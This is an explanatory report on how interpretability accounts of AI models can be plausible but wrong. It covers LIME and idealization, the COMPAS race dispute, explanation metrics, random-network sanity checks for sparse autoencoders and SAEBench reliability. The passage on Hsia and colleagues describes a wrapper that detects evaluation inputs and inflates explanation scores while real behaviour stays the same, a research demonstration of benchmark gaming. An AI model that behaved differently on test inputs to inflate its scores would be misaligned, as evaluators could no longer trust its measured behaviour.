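# Plausible but wrong summaries of AI model behavior, and how to detect them

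## What a compressed account of a model is

A compressed account of an AI model is a description of its behavior or internals that is much shorter than the model and leaves something out. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs, rely on such accounts because the networks are too large to follow directly. Some have hundreds of billions of connections, and training sets their strengths without a programmer choosing them. An account may be a sentence, a short equation, a ranking of inputs by importance, or one internal quantity that seems to drive a behavior. Any of these can convince a careful reader and still misdescribe the model.

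In an invented example, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs, here into yes and no) screens email. It outputs yes whenever a message contains cue A, say a suspicious link, or cue B, a forged sender address. An analyst who does not know this rule samples 1,000 messages, 20 of which contain B without A. The analyst writes, "The classifier outputs yes when A is present." That account matches the classifier on 98% of the sample. The classifier is then used in a new setting, where 300 of every 1,000 messages contain B without A. Agreement falls to 70%, although neither the classifier nor the account has changed. The first sample already showed the problem, because all 20 misses contained B and lacked A, but an analyst who looks only at the average will not see that pattern.

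A compressed account has three parts: the summary, the behavior its author wants to explain, and the inputs the author means it to cover. The analyst supplied only the summary. If the analyst had added "for messages like these 1,000", the 70% in the new setting would not count against the account, but with "for all email" the account would have been wrong from the start. The analyst also needed to state the behavior, because "yes when A is present" could be a prediction of the classifier's outputs or a claim about what the classifier uses to produce them. The prediction was good in the first sample, but the claim was wrong even there because it leaves out B.

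### Looking inside a network

Many accounts of a model describe what happens between its input and output. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes a neural network as a large number of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the signals it receives and, if the sum is high enough, passes on a signal. The units are arranged in layers, and signals pass from one layer to the next. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space.

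Researchers study directions because single units are hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the main alternative, the linear representation hypothesis. On this view a concept corresponds to a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, and report that the strong version, in which all of them do, is false for some models. A feature is a direction or unit that someone claims stands for one concept the model uses, though Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition.

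To find a direction for a concept they already have in mind, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. For example, they collect activations from French and English sentences, label them by language, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it.

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called PC1, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. A researcher can keep the first few directions and discard the rest. The method cannot return more directions than an activation has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than that, which is possible as long as each feature is rarely active.

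A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations to get past this limit. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each entry of z, called a latent, is either zero or active at some positive strength. Each column of D holds the direction of one latent, so the second equation adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its strength. In a common version, training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. The penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given token, which makes the autoencoder sparse.

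For example, suppose an activation holds three numbers, (2.0, 1.1, 0.1), c is zero, and one latent with direction (1, 0.5, 0) is active at strength 2. The rebuilt activation is (2.0, 1.0, 0), and the reconstruction error is (0, 0.1, 0.1). Researchers often report such errors as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. Real dictionaries are much larger. Sharkey and colleagues mention one for GPT-4 with 16 million latents.

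These equations don't define what a latent means. A person or another model has to read the texts on which it is active and propose a description. An account built on an SAE can therefore fail because the dictionary misses part of the activation, or because the description mislabels a latent that the dictionary captured well.

Probes, principal components and SAEs describe activations, while ablation and steering change them. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction, and then runs the rest of the network to see how the output changes. In steering, the researcher instead adds a multiple of the direction. Such interventions can distinguish what a model uses from what merely accompanies its behavior, though they introduce their own errors.

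### Plausible, faithful and adequate

An account is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes on a stated range of inputs. It is adequate if it meets a stated threshold on a stated test and set of inputs.

People tend to find an account of a model plausible when it resembles how they would do the task themselves, but networks often do it differently. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network, similar in design to a language model, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add the numbers and carry. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. It would have been easy to believe that the network carried, and if its sums were right, that account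 would have predicted its outputs despite being wrong about its method.

The email classifier shows that an account can have any one of these properties without the other two. Set the test at 95% agreement:

- "Yes when A is present" is only plausible once the classifier has moved to the new setting. It scores 70% there, and it is false as a description of the rule. In the first sample it was adequate as well.
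- Suppose that, by accident, a stray formatting mark appears in exactly those messages of the first sample that contain A. "Yes when the formatting mark is present" then scores 98% and passes. Few readers would believe it, and they would be right, since the classifier never responds to the mark.
- "B on its own is enough for a yes" is faithful on every input. An analyst who has seen B alone in 20 messages out of 1,000 may well dismiss those cases as noise. The statement also fails the test if someone treats it as the whole rule: if A appears without B in 400 messages, predicting yes only when B is present gives 60% agreement.

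A test can therefore fail a true statement because it is incomplete, or pass a false one because the sample contains few counterexamples. The complete rule, "yes when A or B is present", passes at 100% in both settings.

Emily Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) discusses two tests for explanations of AI systems. The first, map, checks whether the explanation gives the same output as the model on every input. Passing it does not show which features the model used. The second, elimination, removes from the input the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. Either test can be made probabilistic by requiring success only above some threshold. Sullivan doubts that a probabilistic test is enough for many purposes, because a person who has received a decision may want the actual reason for it, not the most probable one.

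Elimination reveals the analyst's mistake on a message that contains B but not A, because removing the supposedly irrelevant B changes the output from yes to no. On a message with both cues, removing B reveals nothing, because A keeps the output at yes. The analyst has to remove A, the supposedly decisive cue, instead. The output still stays at yes, which exposes the second route to that answer.

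### When leaving something out is harmless

If every compressed account omits something, omission alone cannot make an account faulty. Fleisher discusses this issue for LIME, a method that explains a complex model's decisions one at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a loan application with a different income or debt, and records how the model classifies each. It then fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The equation shows which features mattered to the decision. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier separating wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background.

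Critics, including Babic and colleagues, object that the linear equation works nothing like the original model and sometimes gives different answers, which leaves users with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts both observations but rejects the conclusion, because respectable science does the same. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but in many conditions the interactions barely affect the pressure, and physicists know when to switch to the more accurate van der Waals equation. This kind of deliberate misrepresentation is called an idealization.

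Fleisher offers three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization rather than a mere distortion. It makes the model simple enough to understand, it shows which factors make no difference, typically by conspicuously setting them to zero, and it isolates one causal pattern of interest from the many present. Fleisher admits that these signs are fallible, since anyone can write down a simple model that is false, so they count only alongside ordinary evidence of success, such as accurate predictions. Fleisher also calls an explanation "locally faithful" if it classifies nearby inputs as the original model does, a property this report calls adequacy.

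Sullivan replies that Fleisher has shown what such methods aim to do, but not that any of them succeeds. The methods' record is mixed at best. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the model it explained nearly 85% of the time, and work by Slack and colleagues, who built cases where LIME and a similar method, SHAP, failed to reveal the feature that mattered most.

Sullivan's contrasting example is a 2021 Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its makers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much further. People used the model to apportion blame for pollution, and the cut-off shifted blame from highways to farms, although as a simplification it looks no worse than assuming that molecules don't interact. The makers later removed the cut-off because of this shift.

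The same test applies to the two cues. The summary "Where B appears alone in at most 2% of messages, the classifier outputs yes when A is present; this ignores a second cue, B" is an idealization. Anyone using it to estimate the number of flagged messages will be at most 20 short in every 1,000, and knows where it stops applying. Without the qualification, the summary becomes an error when someone applies it to the new setting. The purpose matters as well as the range. If the classifier judged loan applications and B were the applicant's race, leaving out B would be a serious error even at 2%, because an auditor would be looking for B. Readers also need to see the qualification. Sullivan notes that most users of the gas law know enough physics to see where it idealizes, whereas many people who receive explanations of AI decisions lack that background.

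### The dispute over COMPAS

These distinctions are hard to apply when nobody can inspect the model, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression, an equation that predicts the odds of a medium or high score rather than a low one. The predictors were race, sex, age, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

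ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a regression on 6,172 defendants in which being Black had a coefficient of 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. ProPublica summarized this as Black defendants being 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for the other factors. The 45% is calculated for the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offense. His predicted chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

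Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduced the large race coefficient but disputed what it means. Their first objection was that ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands and treated everyone within a band alike. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lower edge of the cloud of points, where people with no criminal history tend to lie. The edge should be a straight line if the formula in Northpointe's guide is right, but it was a curve, steep for the young and flatter at older ages. They estimated that a 26-year-old's raw score is about 0.8 points higher than that of a 44-year-old with the same record, yet both fall in ProPublica's middle band. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, a race coefficient can absorb age effects that the bands miss.

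Their second objection, which would hold even if the age variable were perfect, is that an accurate equation that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race. After subtracting their age curve from the general score, they predicted the remainder with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model only from 0.573 to 0.562, and more flexible methods gained about as little. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. However, adding race did reduce the error for every method they tried.

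ProPublica has a reasonable defense against the second objection. The 45% figure from its regression describes who receives higher scores, and such a disparity can exist even if the formula doesn't use race. The objection therefore applies to reading the regression as a description of how COMPAS works, but not to the narrower claim about who receives higher scores. The first objection applies to both, because "adjusting for age" means little if the adjustment is poor. ProPublica also found, without relying on the regression, that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants.

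Northpointe had objected to the analysis for a different reason. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, on the company's website, maintains that the scores are equally accurate for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters replied that their regression adjusts for the different rates of reoffending they were accused of ignoring. The exchange did not settle whether three age bands were enough.

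The critics' account is open to the same doubts, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses without the formula. Northpointe told them that they had mistaken an informal description in a practitioners' guide for the technical specification. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they replied that the description was an equation, and that the company's remark about "variable transformations" suggested they were right about the curve. Another correction did change their results. They had found that COMPAS depended surprisingly little on criminal history, but Northpointe pointed out that they had counted charges, while the tool counts arrests. When they reran the analysis with arrests, a dependence on criminal history began to show.

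## What explanation scores measure, and when they fail to tell a real finding from an artifact

Researchers who study an open neural network have all of its weights, unlike the outsiders who studied COMPAS. But they have no list of the concepts the network uses, so they can't check an account directly either and rely on scores instead. These scores measure how well the model's activations can be reconstructed from the account, whether the model's output stays about the same when the reconstructed activations replace the originals, whether a description predicts when a feature is active, or whether an intervention has the predicted effect. An account can do well on one of these and badly on another.

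### Rebuilding activations and preserving outputs

The most common score for an SAE is explained variance, which is one minus the FVU:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E is the average over many tokens. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. The score depends only on the sum of the active directions. Many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same sum, so a high score does not show that the latents correspond to features the model uses. The score also weights each part of the activation by its size, whether or not that part affects the output.

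To measure the effect on the output, researchers put the rebuilt activation into the model, let the remaining layers run, and record how much worse the model predicts text. This is the splice cost. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, divide it by the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

relative splice cost = (L_rebuilt − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

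L is the model's prediction error. If the error is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the rebuilt activation and 8.0 with zeros, then the rebuilt activation adds 0.2, which is 4% of the 5.0 that zeros add. The percentage is small partly because zeros raise the error so much. It is also an average, so an SAE can lose something that matters in only a few texts and still score well.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

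When a model classifies text, the explanation is often a set of highlighted words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defines two scores for these highlights. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its chosen class given the whole text x, m(r) its confidence in that class given only the highlighted words r, and m(x∖r) its confidence in that class given only the remaining words.

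comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a movie review is positive. Its confidence falls to 40% when the highlighted words are removed and to 65% when only those words are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.30, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, although some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

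The email classifier from the previous section shows why both scores are necessary. If a message contains both cues and only A is highlighted, sufficiency is perfect, but comprehensiveness is zero because B alone still produces a yes. The zero shows that the highlight is incomplete. Highlighting the whole message would score well on both without explaining anything, so DeYoung and colleagues either limit the highlight to the average length that human annotators marked or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

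They also scored random highlights for comparison. On movie reviews, highlights from LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random ones. On a fact-checking dataset, they took highlights from a model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. These had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, against 0.034 for random highlights, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122. Without the random highlights, a reader could not have known that the attention highlights scored almost no better than chance.

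Both scores depend on the model's output on fragments, which differ from the text it was trained on. Its confidence may fall because the evidence was removed, or only because the input is unlike its training text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by wrapping a movie-review classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a full review, a set of highlighted words, or a review with those words missing. The wrapper passes full reviews to the original classifier, so their predictions and highlights stay the same. It reports complete confidence in the predicted class for highlighted words alone, and none for the remaining text. Comprehensiveness for attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, random highlights scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best method scored without it.

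This wrapper shows that a score can change enormously while the model's behavior on real reviews stays the same. It does not show that ordinary models have inflated scores, because nobody would build such a wrapper by accident. One proposed repair is to retrain the model on texts with words removed, but Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a gentler repair that perturbs the model's representation of a word instead of deleting the word. Sun still treats the results as narrow diagnostic tests. In Sun's experiments, highlights that scored well for faithfulness were not always good indicators of whether a model had used the text it was given.

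### Predicting when a feature fires and what an intervention does

Researchers usually have one language model label a latent by describing the texts that activate it. To score the label, they have a second model use it to predict which new texts will activate the latent. In "fuzzing", the version that Heap and colleagues use most, the second model is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall where the latent is active. A good score shows that the label predicts the latent's activity, but not that the latent plays an important role in the model or that the label describes anything sophisticated, since a latent that fires only on the word "the" is very easy to label.

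Sparse probing starts from a concept instead. Researchers choose the few latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, fit a simple classifier to them, and report its accuracy on new texts. As with any other probe, the classifier can score well even if the model doesn't use the information.

RAVEL tests the effects of causal edits. Researchers train a mask to select some of the latents for "Paris", then replace their values with those for "Tokyo" while a language model processes a statement about Paris. If the selected latents represent the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. RAVEL averages the success rate for the intended change and the success rate for leaving other facts alone. A high score shows that the selected latents can change the answer selectively, but not whether the model normally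 uses them or whether some other set would work as well.

### When a high score is evidence

A high score supports an account only if the score would have been unlikely had the account been false. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(high score | account true) / P(high score | account false)

The odds that an account is true after it passes a test equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, the pass rate of true accounts divided by the pass rate of false ones. For example, if researchers test 100 accounts, of which 20 are true, and 18 of the true accounts and 48 of the false ones pass, the ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. Of the 66 accounts that passed, 18 are true, so a pass raises the chance that an account is true from 20% to only 27%. If the same 18 true accounts pass but only 4 false ones do, the ratio is 18, and a pass raises the chance to 82%.

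Most papers report only that their account scored well, which reveals little about how often a wrong account would also score well. To help estimate that rate, researchers can build a null model by removing the structure that the account claims to describe, then run the same analysis and see how often it still produces a high score. The estimate covers only one way of being wrong. Testing labels on a network with random weights shows how often they score well when there is nothing learned to find, but not how often a label scores well when it misdescribes a feature that the model did learn.

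### Random networks

Heap and colleagues applied this test to SAEs. They compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers, and randomized the other weights. A third was the model before training. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input each time it appeared. They trained SAEs on all of these and scored the labels of 100 latents from each.

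In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap in label scores was wider in the small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. The increase in prediction error from splicing can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly whichever activations it receives.

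A random network can yield latents with good labels because it preserves much of the structure in its input. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries of z are active, so an SAE could still find them along the new directions. Real layers are more complicated, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even add sparse structure. When they passed pure noise through a small random network, an SAE needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the noise itself. They did not determine whether preserved or added structure explains the Pythia results.

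Heap and colleagues did find a different measurement that separated the trained models from the random ones: the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. This entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In trained models, it rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, so many of their well-labeled latents probably just detected particular words.

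These results show that a high average label score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the model learned. The labels may still be accurate, since "Fires on the word Paris" can correctly describe a latent in a random network. A feature found in both trained and random networks may also still be useful to the trained one, which has to represent the current word too. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. The outcome also depends on the data. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, do not already appear as sparse patterns in the input.

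### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the SAE. They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 active features, drawn from 3,200 known directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the truth exactly. For each true feature f, Korznikov and colleagues looked for the most similar latent direction d:

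recovery(f) = the highest value of cos(f, d) over all latents

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 that they are at right angles.

On artificial data in which some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, recovered 43%. Explained variance therefore did not distinguish TopK from the others, even though it found several times as many features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Because recovery depends so heavily on the design and the data, these results do not show that SAEs in general miss nine features in ten. The artificial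 data also left out the correlations between features that exist in real networks.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mostly from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds with random parts. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random, which largely fixes the texts that activate each latent. The ICML conference abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives these scores for the partly random and fully trained SAEs, respectively: 0.87 and 0.90 for labels, 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing.

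These figures come from whichever partly random SAE did best on each score. The fuller results for one design, BatchTopK, at the middle layer of the model are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one latent) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
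| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No partly random sparse autoencoder (SAE) matches the trained one in every comparison. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The partly random SAEs are also less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the nearly frozen decoder can still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and labels and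 sparse probes depend on that firing. With the encoder frozen instead, only about 30% of the BatchTopK latents had label scores above 0.7.

The experiment nonetheless shows why a score needs a baseline. A sparse probing score of 0.69, reported alone, gives readers little reason to think that the dictionary's directions were learned. For causal editing, the trained SAEs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.049 across training runs, far more than the difference of 0.008 between the trained SAEs and the nearly frozen ones, so the likelihood ratio for that comparison is close to 1. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

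### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks can contain the same kind of error, and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate.

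The paper runs its own small version of the dead salmon study. It feeds 300 sentences from movie reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights, then tests whether each principal component at each layer correlates with the sentiment of the sentence. Several do at the usual 5% threshold, though a standard correction for multiple tests should remove these findings. A probe on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance. The correction helps less here, because even a random network's activations carry information about the words. A probe on the trained network therefore has to beat the probe on the random one, not just chance.

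Treating an explanation as an estimate means stating which questions about the model it should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)]

The average runs over questions q, and D measures the difference between the two answers. For the email classifier, each question might be what it outputs for a particular message, and the allowed explanations might be rules that use a single cue. D might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average error is the share of messages that a rule gets wrong. If the analyst reports these choices, readers can see that rules with two cues were never considered.

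Researchers should then report how much the explanation changes with the random seed or the sample, and test it against null models. These tests can take little compute. If the result on the real network beats the results on all B randomized copies, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get just below 5%. Besides randomizing all the weights, researchers can randomize a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the network. Each of these rules out a different alternative explanation for the result.

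More data and better null models will not help when several explanations fit equally well. If every message contained either both cues, A and B, or neither, "yes when A is present" and "yes when B is present" would both always be right, and another million such messages would not decide between them. The analyst has to remove one cue at a time and see whether the answer changes. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this problem, called non-identifiability, is the deeper cause of many failures in the field. Neural networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behavior, so even causal tests can support accounts that contradict each other. Where that happens, the paper recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. A claim that a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that rules out the other explanations.

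### An audit of the scores

Null models test whether a score can distinguish a real finding from an artifact. Researchers who design SAEs also need scores that can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones, and they usually take these scores from a collection called SAEBench. Chanin (2026) ran three tests on these scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

The two scores that did worst both involve removing latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to one probe, such as a probe for one profession, and checks whether probes for other professions are affected less. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on skewed data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are removed.

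Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. RAVEL's combined score and a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets barely changed. But TPP with 50 latents removed averaged only 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably show which was better.

The next test tracked the scores during training, which ought to improve an SAE. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR got worse as training went on. At the more usual setting of 10 latents, SCR still declined for two of the four SAEs. Chanin also trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and checked which scores differed more between variants than chance would explain. Only seven of 34 did: four measures of reconstruction, the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one latent and with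 five, and RAVEL's combined score. For several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have reported a winner that another run would overturn. Failing to separate the variants is weaker evidence against a score than declining during training, because the four variants may have been about equally good.

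For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Sparse probing scores mostly tracked how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features the SAEs could be expected to learn. With 16 latents, however, the scores barely distinguished the SAEs on single features, because nearly all of them scored above 0.99 although their true match varied from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting had almost no correlation with the true match. SCR with 500 latents had a correlation of −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at its usual setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

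Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The seven scores that separated similar SAEs may still not be valid, since a precise score can measure the wrong thing. Four of them measure reconstruction, and in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with equal explained variance recovered very different numbers of features. RAVEL was also precise, but Chanin could not check it against known features because it requires real language.

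### Scores based on human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer to these negative results in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They studied SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs whose contents people had already labeled. One set shows birds, with labels such as "striped belly".

MATCHScore measures how well the activity of the latents lines up with the labels. For each label, it uses the latent, or group of up to three latents, that is active on the set of photographs most closely matching those with the label. F1 measures the match by combining precision, the share of photographs activating the latent or group that have the label, and recall, the share of photographs with the label that activate it.

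F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 photographs show a striped belly and a latent is active on 8 photographs, 6 of them striped, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. MATCHScore is the average over all labels.

A latent can match a label for the wrong reason, for instance because striped birds tend to appear against similar backgrounds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a breast that changes from solid to spotted. They then checked whether the latents matched to "spotted" switched on and those matched to "solid" switched off:

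TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Δadd is the average change in activity for the attribute the edit adds, and Δrem is the change for the attribute it removes. Activity is 1 if any matched latent is active and 0 otherwise.

Both scores dropped clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. Two existing scores failed the same check. One, which measures whether a latent responds to similar images, hardly changed. The other, which measures whether nearby images stay close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

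So it is possible to build scores that distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, but this is an easier test than the earlier ones. The vision models were fully trained throughout, so the result does not show whether the scores would distinguish a trained network from a random one, as Heap and colleagues tried to do. Klotz and colleagues also did not test SAEs in which only some parts are random.

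They found that chance matches become more common as the dictionary grows, because there are more latents to choose from. To compare SAEs of different sizes, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE. Even after this correction, a better match did not always mean a better response to the edited pictures. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, MATCHScore rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Both scores also depend on the annotations, so they don't count concepts that an SAE finds but nobody labeled.

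## What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) almost never reconstructs an activation x exactly. No latent represents the residual e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the reconstruction, so an account built from latents leaves it out. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the size of the residual, and the increase in the model's loss when x̂ replaces x measures its effect on the model's predictions.

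The size of an SAE's reconstruction error can be a poor guide to how much the error affects the model's output. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first has a variance of 99 across tokens, but later layers don't use it. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the next word. An SAE that reconstructs only the first number has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1% but ruins the prediction, while one that reconstructs only the second has an FVU of 99% and leaves the prediction unchanged.

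Real networks show milder versions of both cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction of highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE still had 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output had two. The survey also describes a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who isolated the part of a concept's direction that most affects which words the model is likely to produce. That part typically held 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. Some difference was to be expected, because they had chosen the part for its influence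 on outputs. The result comes from a proprietary model, and nobody has yet replicated it.

### How one direction hides the rest

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Later layers attend heavily to these tokens. Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that massive activations can dominate the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). They call the remaining variance the content variance.

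To see what this does to the score, split both the activation and the error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up. If w₁ is PC1's share of the total variance, then

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

Each FVU on the right compares the error in one part with the variance of the same part. Delisle and Tan's SAEs rebuilt PC1 so well that it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term therefore changes little, and gives

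FVU_content ≈ FVU_total × 1 / (1 − w₁)

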